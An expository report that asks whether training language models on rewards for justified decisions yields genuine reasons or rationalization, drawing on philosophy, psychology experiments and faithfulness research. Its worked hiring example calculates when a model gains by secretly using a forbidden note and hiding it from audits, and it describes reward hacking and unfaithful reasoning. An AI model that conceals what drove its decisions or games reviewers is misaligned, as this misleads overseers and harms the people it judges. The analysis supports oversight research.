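# Does rewarding justifiable decisions produce genuine reasons or skilled rationalization?

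## Good reasons, actual reasons and rationalizations

Judges, hiring managers and permit officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. Developers of language models now ask the same of their systems, and they can train a model by rewarding outputs that an evaluator finds well defended. Having to give reasons might improve the decisions, because an agent may drop choices it can't defend. Or it might improve only the defences and leave the decisions as they were. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have all worked on parts of this problem, often under different names.

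Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. The model rejects a candidate and gives a two-year gap in her work experience as the reason. A reviewer could ask whether the rejection was justified, which depends on the job and the candidate. The reviewer could also ask why the model rejected her, and whether the gap was the actual reason. If the job demands recent practice, the gap could be a good reason to reject her even if the model did so because of her first name. The stated reason could also be accurate but poor, if the model did reject her for the gap but she had spent those two years on a relevant degree.

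The worry about names has some basis. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen models on matched CVs of men and women. GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, favoured the man in 1,750 pairs and the woman in 827, a net advantage for men of 1.92 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points, and two models showed no measurable gap. Gaps of this size mean that gender left most decisions unchanged, so a reviewer cannot infer from them why a model rejected a particular candidate.

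### Kinds of reason

Philosophers distinguish three kinds of reason for action. A normative or justifying reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is one that the agent took to favour the action and acted on. An explanatory reason is anything that helps to explain the action, whether or not the agent considered it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax is justified because it will reduce child obesity, but the ministers may have acted because some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. Nothing justifies the killing. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason, and his jealousy helps to explain the killing even though he does not weigh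 it as a consideration.

Experimenters usually look for a consideration that caused the decision, so that changing it would tend to change the decision. This report calls that the actual reason, a simpler concept than a motivating reason. The stated reason is the consideration that the agent cites. A justification is an argument that the decision was right, and it can be sound whether or not it influenced the decision.

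The causal definition counts unnoticed influences as actual reasons, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such an influence may explain a person's choice without being their motivating reason. For example, an unfamiliar name on a CV might make a candidate seem less experienced to a recruiter, who then rejects her for seeming inexperienced. If the recruiter cites "too little experience", they correctly report the immediate reason but leave out the influence of the name. On the causal definition both are actual reasons, so the recruiter's account is more incomplete than false. The candidate has good cause to care about the omission, since she would have got an interview with another name.

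### Davidson's "because"

An agent can have a good reason for an action and perform the action, but not because of that reason. The American philosopher Donald Davidson made this point in a 1963 paper, later reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On his account, a reason for an action combines a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind with a belief that this action is of that kind. Suppose a driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal, knows that raising his arm is how to do it, and raises his arm. All of this could be true even if he raised his arm only to wave to a friend. His reason for signalling explains his action only if, in Davidson's words, "the agent performed the action because he had the reason". Davidson took this "because" to be causal.

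His paper overturned a consensus that reasons could not be causes, as *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts. His argument for the causal view was largely that nobody had a better account of the word "because", and Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, thinks that opponents have since supplied some. Capraru instead defends the causal view on the grounds that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be a remarkable coincidence if their reasons did not cause their actions. That argument is weaker when the agent also supplies the reasons. If a screening model's decisions always fit its stated reasons, the model may have chosen those reasons to fit the decisions.

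Causation is not quite enough either. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, repeats Davidson's later example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope. The thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. His wish caused the fall, but he never chose to let go. Similarly, suppose the gap in the CV influences a hiring model only because career gaps correlate with motherhood in its training data. The model would accept her without the gap, so the stated reason passes a causal test, even though lack of experience played no part in the gap's effect.

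Some philosophers doubt that causes matter much here. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) compare an automated decision with a ruling under appeal. The appeal judge reviews the reasons in the written opinion and does not ask whether the trial judge's past as a prosecutor made her favour the police. They conclude that people can trust a reliable, justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. But they make an exception for evidence of a bribe, and it is hard to keep that exception small. A bribed judge may write a sound opinion today and an equally sound-looking one for the opposite result tomorrow. Similarly, if the candidate's name drove the decision in the hiring case, nobody can use the remark about the gap to predict how the model will treat the next candidate who has one. Babic and colleagues would catch part of this problem by checking the pattern of outcomes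 as well as single decisions, but that is already partly a search for causes.

### Ways for an account to go wrong

Accounts that don't match the actual reason can be sorted by whether the speaker knows that reason and whether the reasoning came before or after the speaker committed to a decision.

A liar knows the actual reason and states a different one to deceive, whereas someone who confabulates believes the false account they give of their own reasons. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes a company director who hires Tim over Arya because of implicit bias. Unaware of the bias, the director explains that Tim was more confident and had more relevant experience, although Arya had done as well in the interview and had just as much experience. Bortolotti defines confabulation by its lack of grounding in evidence rather than by its falsity, because an ungrounded story can turn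 out true by luck, though she grants that most are false.

The director's explanation alone reveals little about why she chose Tim, because she could have said the same thing in other situations. She might have misread the CVs and chosen Tim because she believed he had more experience, in which case her explanation would be accurate but her belief mistaken. Or she might have heard the question as a request for a justification, and given a reason that generally counts in hiring without meaning to report what moved her.

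Davidson used "rationalization" neutrally, for any explanation that gives the agent's own reason, but psychologists use it for a justification built for a decision that something else produced. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes it as rational action in reverse. The agent acts first and then infers beliefs and desires that fit the action, rather than using beliefs and desires to work out what to do. For example, someone who shoots a man may conclude from having done so that the man was a threat. Some people rationalize knowingly, to escape blame, and others convince themselves as well.

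Motivated reasoning starts earlier than rationalization. It works towards a conclusion the reasoner already favours, stressing what supports it and playing down the rest. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) applies this idea from psychology to language models. In one case, a model trained for the paper produced reasoning in favour of writing a racist essay, on the grounds that the essay would anger people and so raise awareness of racism.

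| | Does the speaker know the actual reason? | When does the reasoning happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Yes | Before or after the decision |
| Confabulation | No | Usually afterwards, when someone asks |
| Rationalization | Sometimes | After the decision |
| Motivated reasoning | Sometimes | Before the final decision, but after a leaning towards it |

The categories overlap. The director's story about Tim is both a confabulation and a rationalization. Researchers also define them differently. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) uses "motivated reasoning" for a model that rationalizes an answer fixed in advance. The test of knowledge is hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear what would count as the model knowing why it gave an answer. Experiments on models therefore tend to measure the mismatch and leave open whether the model is being deceitful.

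### How reward training works

A language model writes text in small pieces, and its parameters, a large set of numbers, determine how probable each next piece is. Training by reward adjusts those numbers according to scores. Howe and Carroll used a simple version in which the model wrote sixteen responses to each prompt and each response received a score. They kept the highest-scoring response as "chosen" and the lowest as "rejected", then updated the model to make text like the chosen response more probable and text like the rejected one less so. They went through their prompts ten times, with fresh responses on each pass. The trained model can be seen as a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions and text, and nobody specifies how it should arrive at high-scoring text.

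Human scoring is slow, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs instead. It receives the prompt and the response, and in some set-ups the reasoning that came before the answer, but usually not the computation behind the output. Given "reject, because of the gap", it can assess whether the gap is a relevant ground and whether the sentence puts the case well. That text does not show whether a different name would have reversed the decision, and the theoretical worry about rewarding justifications begins with this missing information.

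A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes out Pythagoras's theorem, gets 13 cm for the third side, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm. Writing out steps often improves the answer, because the model can build on its intermediate results. The steps also seem to show how the model reached its answer. But if the prompt includes the false statement that the three sides sum to 32 cm, a model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from.

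### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to readers, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer. Their example is a system with an added component that learns to write explanations from human-written ones. Its explanations will sound right to humans, but nothing in its training ties them to what the rest of the system did. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the model's answer is wrong. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) cites a warning from the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu against confusing a faithful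 explanation with a correct argument for the answer, which would be just as correct if the model had never used it.

Barez and colleagues set out conditions for a model's stated reasoning to be faithful. The conclusion must depend causally on the steps, so that replacing a step with its negation would affect the conclusion. The account must also be complete, which means giving all the critical causes but not every internal computation. They add that the reasoning should be sound, but concede that this is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Soundness seems to belong with justification, and treating it there is clearer.

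Researchers often test whether an answer depends on a hidden influence by adding a cue, such as a suggested answer, and then removing it. Mirtaheri and Belkin put the same multiple-choice question to a model with and without a hint. If the model picks the hinted option only when the hint is present, the hint changed its answer. If it picks that option both times, it merely agrees with the hint. The chain of thought may read the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the run without the hint.

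A faithful chain of thought can still record motivated reasoning, as Howe and Carroll point out. Suppose the screening model dwells on a gap in one candidate's CV, passes over a similar gap in a rival's, and recommends the rival. The model may have taken each step in the text, and its answer may have depended on each. The text would then accurately report a skewed process, but it would fail the completeness condition because it omits whatever skewed the process. If the text also began by stating that the hiring manager prefers the rival and that the model should look for grounds to choose them, it could meet every condition for faithfulness, and the reasoning would be just as motivated.

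### What the evidence has to decide

Suppose the company now rewards its model for rejections that a reviewer finds well justified. The reward may change how the model makes decisions. The model would then reject candidates because of relevant gaps and stop rejecting those it has no good reason to reject, so its stated reasons would become its actual reasons. Alternatively, the reward may improve only the explanations, while candidates' names continue to influence decisions as before. The explanations become more convincing in both cases, so reading them is not enough to tell which has happened.

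The justification gap is the difference between how much a factor influences decisions and how much the stated reasons reflect that influence. If names change one decision in twenty and no explanation mentions a name, there is a gap. Rewarding justifiable decisions would close the gap if it produced genuine reasons, but would leave it open or widen it if it produced skilled rationalization. The gap can also close because the model's explanations start to mention the influence of names, which makes the explanations more honest but the decisions no better. Researchers therefore have to measure what influences the decisions separately from what the explanations mention.

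Reasons that begin as rationalizations may later come to govern decisions. Cushman argues that people adopt the stories they tell about their choices and reason from them afterwards. In experiments, people who choose between two things they value about equally go on to value the chosen one more and choose it more often. People will even defend choices they never made, an effect known as choice blindness. Cushman's explanation is that instincts, habits and social norms carry useful information that deliberate reasoning lacks. In Fiji, custom forbids pregnant women to eat certain seafood, much of it toxic, though most women follow the custom without knowing about the toxins. A mother who explained her avoidance by saying she believed the fish was dangerous would be inventing her reason, but the belief would be true, and she could later use it to keep the fish from her baby.

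The hiring director, having explained her choice of Tim by his confidence, may likewise come to believe that confidence matters and turn down the next candidate for lacking it. Her rationalization would then have become an actual reason, though not necessarily a good one. Cushman's argument that rationalization is useful depends on the habits behind it being adaptive, and he accepts that rationalizing a plain error would only spread the error into a person's beliefs. The director would therefore learn little from rationalizing a bias against Arya.

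Reward training could produce a similar drift in a language model. A "chosen" response contains a decision and a reason, and the update makes both more probable. If the model writes its reason before its decision, later decisions may come to depend on a stated reason that had no effect at first. The same test would then show a rationalization early in training and an actual reason some weeks later.

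## What a reward for justifications selects for, in theory

Training by reward can favour one policy over another only if the two earn different rewards. The reward, R(x, a, t), usually depends only on the input x, the action a and the accompanying text t. A policy's expected reward is the average of R over the training inputs and the actions and texts the policy produces in response. Such a reward does not depend on what caused the action. Two policies that produce the same actions and texts with the same probabilities on every training input therefore earn the same expected reward, even if one gives its actual reasons and the other invents its reasons.

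*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about reward models, since they have access only to the text. A reward for correct answers alone carries even less information. According to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a mathematical analysis of how rewards shape policies, a model trained on such a reward can save effort by guessing or retrieving the answer and then writing a plausible derivation, which earns the same reward as a real one. Scoring the individual steps as well doesn't remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that models can learn to write steps that look sound to a reward model but have no bearing on the final answer. It compares the resulting text to a defence attorney, because the text argues for a conclusion that the model reached by some hidden shortcut.

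The argument is narrower than it may sound, because on the causal definition two policies with different actual reasons must act differently on some possible input. Suppose one screening model rejects candidates for career gaps and another rejects them for unfamiliar names. Their decisions match only if every candidate with one trait also has the other. Once the training files include candidates with only one, the decisions diverge and the reward may favour one model, though not necessarily the better one. If the company scores decisions against the past choices of managers who were biased against unfamiliar names, the model that rejects those names will score higher, provided it cites a different reason.

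Identical behaviour earns the same reward whatever caused it. When behaviour differs, the reward can reinforce the wrong causes if a hidden influence helps the model score well and mentioning that influence lowers its score.

### A worked example

Suppose a model recommends which job applicants to hire, and a clerical error leaves a note of the hiring manager's private verdict in every applicant's file. The company forbids the model to use the note. The model receives a reward of 1 when its recommendation matches a later panel's decision and 0 when it doesn't. Its recommendations match 60% of the time when it uses only the CV and 90% of the time when it follows the note. A reviewer reads each explanation and deducts 0.5 if it discloses that the model used the note.

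A model that ignores the note earns 0.6 on average. One that uses the note and admits it earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. One that uses the note but bases its explanation on the CV earns 0.9. By rewarding accuracy and penalising admissions, the company unintentionally favoured models that use the note and hide it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a similar pattern in experiments on language models, where training made models exploit a spurious signal more often without making them mention it more often.

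Suppose the company adds an audit that removes the note from some files and runs the model again to see whether the recommendation changes. The audit catches hidden use with probability d, and the model loses 0.5 each time it is caught. Hidden use then earns 0.9 − 0.5d on average, which is less than 0.6 only if d is greater than 0.6. An audit that catches half the cases isn't enough, because hidden use still earns 0.65.

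| | No audit | Audit catches 40% | Audit catches 80% | Audit catches 80%, admission is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the note | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Uses it and admits it | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Uses it and hides it | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The threshold is the gain from cheating divided by the penalty, here 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Doubling the penalty to 1 would lower it to 0.3, but with a penalty below 0.3, cheating would earn a higher reward even under a perfect audit. False alarms raise the threshold. If the audit also penalises a fraction f of the decisions that ignored the note, then d − f has to exceed 0.6. If a reviewer flagged 70% of the cheating and 20% of the honest work, hidden use would still earn a higher average reward, 0.55 compared with 0.5.

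If the company mostly wants honesty, it might stop deducting anything for admitted use of the note. Using the note and admitting it then earns 0.9, which is more than the model gets for ignoring the note, and more than it gets for hidden use if the audit catches any. The model's explanations are now accurate, but its reasons are still bad, because it relies on the forbidden note in every file. To get a model that ignores the note, the company needs an audit that catches more than 60% of hidden use and a deduction of more than 0.3 for admitted use. It could also delete the notes, but hiding a candidate's gender is harder, because blanking out the name leaves other clues in the CV.

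These calculations show which policy earns the most reward, but training may not find it, because an update can only strengthen responses the model already sometimes produces. However, a model can easily leave out a sentence about a note by chance, so hidden use of the note would probably appear early in training.

### When the reward could track causes

Hidden use increases the reward in the example because the explanation can cite anything in the CV without penalty. A training set-up could limit that freedom.

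The company could make the model write its justification first and make the recommendation depend on it. Writing the justification first doesn't ensure that dependence, since the model may have settled on an answer before it starts to write. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures the causal importance of a chain of thought to the answer and whether someone could verify the answer from it. Rewarding correct answers guaranteed neither, even where accuracy improved. Adding both measures to the reward helped, as did training on a small set of reasoning written by experts.

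*Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded models for depending on their reasoning in tasks where they could act or abstain. It found no measurable improvement over a reward for accuracy alone, and even the targeted dependence did not increase. The paper's explanation is that tampering with the reasoning text changes decisions mostly by disrupting the format, so a model can earn the reward by depending on the presence of some text in that position, whatever the text says. Measuring dependence on content requires a comparison with meaningless filler. Repeated runs with the same reward also differed more than runs with different rewards, so a difference between single runs could easily be due to chance.

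Even if the recommendation depends on what the model wrote, the note may have influenced that text. A model could read "reject" in the file, write three paragraphs about a career gap, and base its recommendation on them without mentioning the note, just as the recruiter didn't mention the unfamiliar name.

A false justification is harder to sustain if it must also predict decisions in other cases. If the model says that a two-year gap justified one rejection, a judge can expect it to reject similar candidates with similar gaps. But the result depends heavily on which cases the judge tests. Suppose that in 95 of 100 files, the notes are negative if and only if the candidate has a gap. A model that follows the notes but cites gaps will behave as predicted in those 95 files, and only the other five can show that its explanation is false. A judge who picks test cases at random might conclude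 that the explanations are 95% accurate.

The judge could also check the justification against behaviour directly, as the audit does. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) bases a reward on this check. It compares pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as a biasing hint, to find out which factors influence the model's decisions. It then rewards explanations that mention those factors and leave out the ones that had no influence. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes another approach, which gives the reward model information about which internal states contributed to the output. Both approaches make an invented excuse less likely to earn reward. But, as in the case where admitting an influence carries no penalty, a model could earn a reward for accurate explanations by following the note and saying so. Comparing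 pairs of inputs also reveals only the influences that somebody thought to vary.

Finally, a consistent rule might be easier to learn than a large stock of excuses. A model that decides by relevant experience and reports that it did so needs to learn only one rule, while a model that decides by the note must also learn to find a respectable reason in each CV. If the difference is large enough, training might settle on the honest rule even with a mediocre audit. This seems the least dependable of the four conditions, because language models can write a plausible case for almost anything before reward training starts, so the excuses may take very little extra learning. *The Policy Cliff* calls the policy that guesses and then fabricates its reasoning a "clever slacker", because it saves effort. Excuses become hard to produce mainly when a judge compares many of them and penalises contradictions.

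### Reasoning with a defence in mind

People also gain from decisions they can defend, and psychologists have rival theories about what this does to their reasoning. Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that someone who wants to reach a conclusion tries to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accepts the conclusion only if the attempt succeeds. A student who hopes to do well may recall past successes more readily than failures, then theorize about why their personality suits academic work. The student doesn't notice that if they had hoped for something else, they would have remembered other things and perhaps justified the opposite conclusion. But strong arguments often force people to accept conclusions they dislike.

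On this theory, having to defend a decision keeps an agent from making choices it can't justify. For example, a manager who prefers Tim to Arya can't build a presentable case for Tim if Arya's record is plainly better, so he has to hire her. If the two records are close, he can make a case for Tim and hire him. Rewarding defensible decisions would therefore reduce bias in clear cases and leave it in close ones. The better an agent is at arguing, the more choices it can defend, so the requirement would constrain a capable language model less.

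Kunda separates this from the reasoning of people who only want to be accurate. They tend to think harder and show less bias, as long as they have a better method available and recognise it as better. Experimenters have often created this desire for accuracy by telling people that they will have to justify their judgments. So the same demand for justification could improve decisions or only make them look better, depending on whether the agent already has a stake in one answer. In the worked example, the note gives the agent that stake.

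The main objection to Kunda's theory is that the bias it describes may be explained without motives. A student who expects to succeed may be reasoning sensibly from what they already believe about themselves. Critics in the 1970s reinterpreted the experiments of the time this way, and some theorists later doubted that evidence could decide between the two explanations. For a language model, the two explanations suggest different remedies. If the bias comes from a stake in the answer, removing the stake should remove the bias. If it comes from associations the model learned before reward training, the bias would remain, and the company would have to change those associations or the information the model gets.

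Mercier and Sperber go further than Kunda in *Why do humans reason?*, proposing that reasoning evolved mainly to produce and evaluate arguments rather than to improve the decisions of a person thinking alone. People search for arguments on their own side, but judge other people's arguments fairly well when they want the truth. When they have only weak intuitions about a choice, they pick the option that is easiest to defend. In one experiment that Mercier and Sperber cite, participants chose between a large chocolate shaped like a cockroach, worth two dollars, and a small heart-shaped one worth 50 cents. Most (68%) chose the cockroach, although 54% thought they would enjoy the heart more. Size and price are easier to defend as reasons than disgust at a chocolate's shape, which sounds irrational.

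The justification seems to have caused the choice here. If the cockroach had been smaller and cheaper, presumably fewer people would have taken it, so "it was bigger and worth more" could pass a counterfactual test. The need for a defence produced a genuine reason and, for many people, a worse choice. Similarly, a screening model rewarded for defensible rejections might stop responding to names and start rejecting people based on their months of unemployment, because reviewers find numbers hard to argue with. Its stated reasons would be its actual reasons, but it might still turn away good candidates.

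Needing a justification can also make people's choices incoherent. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, whose work Mercier and Sperber draw on, asked people to imagine that they had just taken a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and whether they would take it again. Most said yes if they had won or if they had lost, but most said no if they didn't yet know the result. The second gamble is the same in every case, but winners can say that they are risking money they have just gained, and losers can say that they want to recover their loss. People who don't know the result can't give either reason.

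Mercier and Sperber don't think such failures are typical. They argue that reasoning usually leads to good decisions because better decisions tend to be easier to justify, and they note that journals publish errors more readily than successes. Their theory therefore predicts that the reward will help where better decisions are easier to justify and do harm where they aren't. Much then depends on who judges the justifications. In the Wason selection task, a puzzle about how to test an "if… then" rule with cards, about 10% of people succeed alone and about 80% succeed in groups, where others can reject their bad arguments.

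Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, replies that even if reasoning evolved for argument, people came to use it for reflective thought and for weighing the consequences of decisions. Similarly, a model that learned to write reasoning because judges liked it may still use the written steps to work out its answer. But Evans's argument gives no reason to expect the reward itself to produce this result.

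### Reasons adopted after the decision

If people adopt their rationalizations, as Cushman argues, excuses that the reward produces could later guide decisions. He describes the step from an action back to beliefs and desires as a form of inference:

P(beliefs, desires | action) ∝ P(action | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The last factor is the prior, or how plausible the beliefs and desires were before the action. Suppose a woman instinctively recoils from a snake without knowing that snakes can be venomous. "Snakes are dangerous because they bite" and "snakes shoot crossbows" would both make sense of her recoil, but she knows enough about animals to rule out the crossbows. She ends up with a true and useful belief, as the mother in Fiji did.

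The formula also shows where the process can fail. Suppose the director who rejected Arya considers two explanations, Arya's lack of experience and her own bias, and each would have made the rejection equally likely. If she gave bias a 5% chance beforehand, she will still give it 5% afterwards. She has learned nothing from the rejection about which explanation is true, so her conclusion depends entirely on the good opinion she already had of herself. Weinberg and Weinberg make a related objection in a commentary on Cushman's paper. They argue that people won't infer a bias from their own behaviour if it doesn't look like a rational motive, and that rationalizing then makes the bias harder to correct. They add that many important modern decisions, such as how much to save for retirement, are far removed from the conditions that shaped our instincts and give too little feedback to train good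 habits.

In his reply, Cushman distinguishes self-serving rationalization, which puts an action in a good light and generally makes reasoning worse, from a self-benefitting kind, which extracts information and improves reasoning. To support the second, he cites work on the bat-and-ball problem, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. People who correctly answer that the ball costs five cents often can't say why at first, and find the sound argument only after some thought. Cushman concedes that laboratory effects of rationalization on preferences are usually small. In one study, experimenters tricked people about which holiday they had chosen, and their preference shifted by 0.06 points on a six-point scale. He argues that such experiments involve random choices, from which a sensible person would learn little anyway. That's a fair defence,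 but it leaves little direct evidence for the useful kind of rationalization.

In a language model, associations learned before reward training might play the role of habit. Suppose the model has learned from many career histories that people who move from nursing into logistics tend to do well. Having to justify its decisions could lead it to state that pattern and apply it to jobs it has never screened for. If it has instead learned associations with names, the same demand could lead it to adopt a bad rule that sounds respectable and apply it to everyone. Cushman's theory predicts that decisions would improve in the first case and that the error would spread in the second, but a reward for persuasive text would reinforce both.

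Altay and Mercier, in another commentary on Cushman, offer a different explanation of why people stick to their rationalizations. By giving a reason, speakers tell an audience that they share its values, acted on them and will go on acting on them. Without the last part the reason would be of almost no use to listeners, so speakers who later ignore their own reasons damage their reputations. On this view the director keeps favouring confident candidates because her colleagues remember what she said about Tim. Altay and Mercier point out that people rationalize less when their actions are private. They also cite a study in which being asked to justify a choice made participants more likely to pick a compromise option in Hong Kong and less likely to in the United States, in line with what each audience would approve of.

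However, Cushman's paper cites evidence that choices change preferences even in people who have forgotten what they chose, and in non-human primates, which don't give reasons to an audience. Reputation can't easily explain these effects. Commitment may also hold people to bad reasons as firmly as to good ones.

The commitment view predicts that if the company scores every response separately during reward training, the model's stated reasons will not constrain its later decisions, because nothing it says about one candidate can lower its score on the next. Those reasons should begin to constrain its decisions if the company keeps a record and deducts points whenever the model departs from a reason it gave before.

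The worked example suggests how large that deduction would have to be. Suppose the model follows the note but always cites the rule it would have used on the CV alone. That rule gives the wrong recommendation in 40% of files and the note does in 10%, so the two disagree in somewhere between 30% and 50% of files, depending on how often both are wrong on the same file. Each disagreement is a departure from the cited rule that can be detected in the record. With a deduction of 0.5, following the note secretly would still earn at least 0.65, against 0.6 for ignoring it. The deduction would have to exceed 0.6 if the two disagree in half the files, and 1 if they disagree in only 30%. Even then, the model could avoid the deduction by citing a reason too vague to commit it to anything, such as "poor fit", unless the company also deducts points for vagueness.

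## Experiments on whether people know why they chose

A screening model that follows a forbidden note can earn a higher score by hiding that it did so. People can misstate their reasons even when they have nothing to gain, because they may not know what influenced them. Psychologists test this by influencing people's choices and then asking them to explain those choices.

### The identical stockings

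*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes one such test. Interviewers in a shop asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and explain their choice. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and when interviewers asked directly whether it could have mattered, virtually all of them denied it. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers like to look at everything before they commit, which favours whatever they see last.

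In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name the first detergent they thought of. The experimenters were looking for the brand Tide. Across eight such tests, memorising a related pair doubled the share of students who gave the target word, from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked about the pairs, about a third of the students thought the pairs had probably had an effect, but these answers were unreliable. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for one, the number of people who reported an influence was more than twice the number who had probably been influenced.

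People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission did not detectably change how moving readers found the scene, but 86% of those who read the description said it had added to the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what plausibly caused it, using ideas they share with everyone around them, rather than by looking back at how they made it. People who are asked why they enjoyed a party say they liked the people there, because that is generally why people enjoy parties. Such explanations are often right, but on this theory an outsider who knows only the general situation should be right just as often.

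Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, tested that prediction with a job application. Women read the file of an applicant for a post as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the file said she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each factor had affected each rating. Their reports about intelligence correlated at 0.94 with the factors' real effects, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The correlations were −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. Outsiders who had only a brief description of each factor gave very similar answers, and for intelligence they did slightly better than the readers,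 at 0.98.

Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

### What a difference between groups leaves open

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their theory in a way that no evidence could refute and had defined causality so that participants could have no access to it. They also found that several of the experiments used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the job application study, they found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes.

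The detergent experiment shows why the definition of causality matters. Suppose that 20 in 100 students say "Tide" after memorising the word pair, and that 10 in 100 would have said it anyway. If memorising the pair never puts anyone off the word, it influences only half of the 20, so a student who explains the answer by saying "my mother uses Tide" may be right. The experimenters know roughly how many students the pair influenced, but not which ones, so they can't show that any particular explanation was false.

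Similarly, the student couldn't report the effect of the word pair without knowing what she would have said otherwise, which she never found out. Readers of the job application also never saw a version without the spilled coffee. Nihm (1984), in *Self-reports on mental processes*, turned this into a recipe for proving that people lack self-insight: show each person only one version of an experiment, deceive them about it, and ask them what the experimenter varied.

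The stockings are harder to explain away, because the four pairs were identical and nobody could have been right that one had a better knit. But a shopper may have felt that the last pair was finer and chosen it for that reason. If so, she reported her impression accurately but didn't notice what had produced it, like the recruiter who doesn't notice that an unfamiliar name made a candidate seem inexperienced. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reappraisal of the case, likewise argues that sceptics are wrong about what introspection should be expected to reveal.

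Nisbett and Wilson conceded some of this. The influences they studied may often have been necessary but not sufficient for a choice, so people who cited something else may have named a more important cause. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Nisbett and Wilson had also looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they predicted what would have an effect no better than their participants did.

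The comparison with outsiders has problems too. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that this comparison confounds any test of the theory. If a reader and an outsider both say that good grades make an applicant seem intelligent, their agreement doesn't show that they reached the answer in the same way, because the reader may be reporting her own thinking while the outsider relies on general knowledge.

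### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch a single person giving a false reason. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one to the participant, who picked it up and, for some of the 15 pairs they saw, explained the choice. In three rounds, the experimenter hid a second photograph behind each of the first two and used a card trick to give the participant the face they had rejected.

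The researchers excluded two of the 120 participants, who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter fumbled it. The other 118 went through 354 swaps and noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, then revealed the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the suspicious photographs. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps, even when the researchers counted people who also picked out some of the wrong photographs.

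Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair of faces. Those with unlimited time noticed more swaps, but those shown less similar faces noticed no more than those shown more similar ones. Among people who missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had swapped the faces.

Raters scored participants' explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap. They found no difference between explanations given after a swap and explanations of real choices. The two sets were also similar in length and amount of laughter. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those explanations.

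A small set of ratings could miss subtler differences, so Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, analysed the wording of 391 explanations from a new group of 80 people. They had encouraged some of these people to talk for up to a minute. They again found very few differences between explanations of choices people had made and explanations of choices they hadn't. One participant, explaining a choice they hadn't made, said the woman looked kind and reminded them of a good friend.

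### What a swap proves

Suppose a participant chooses a photograph of a blonde woman, receives the photograph of the dark-haired woman he rejected, and says he chose it for her dark hair. That can't have been his reason, because the woman he chose was blonde. The experimenters can establish this without comparing him with anyone else, so the objection to group averages doesn't apply.

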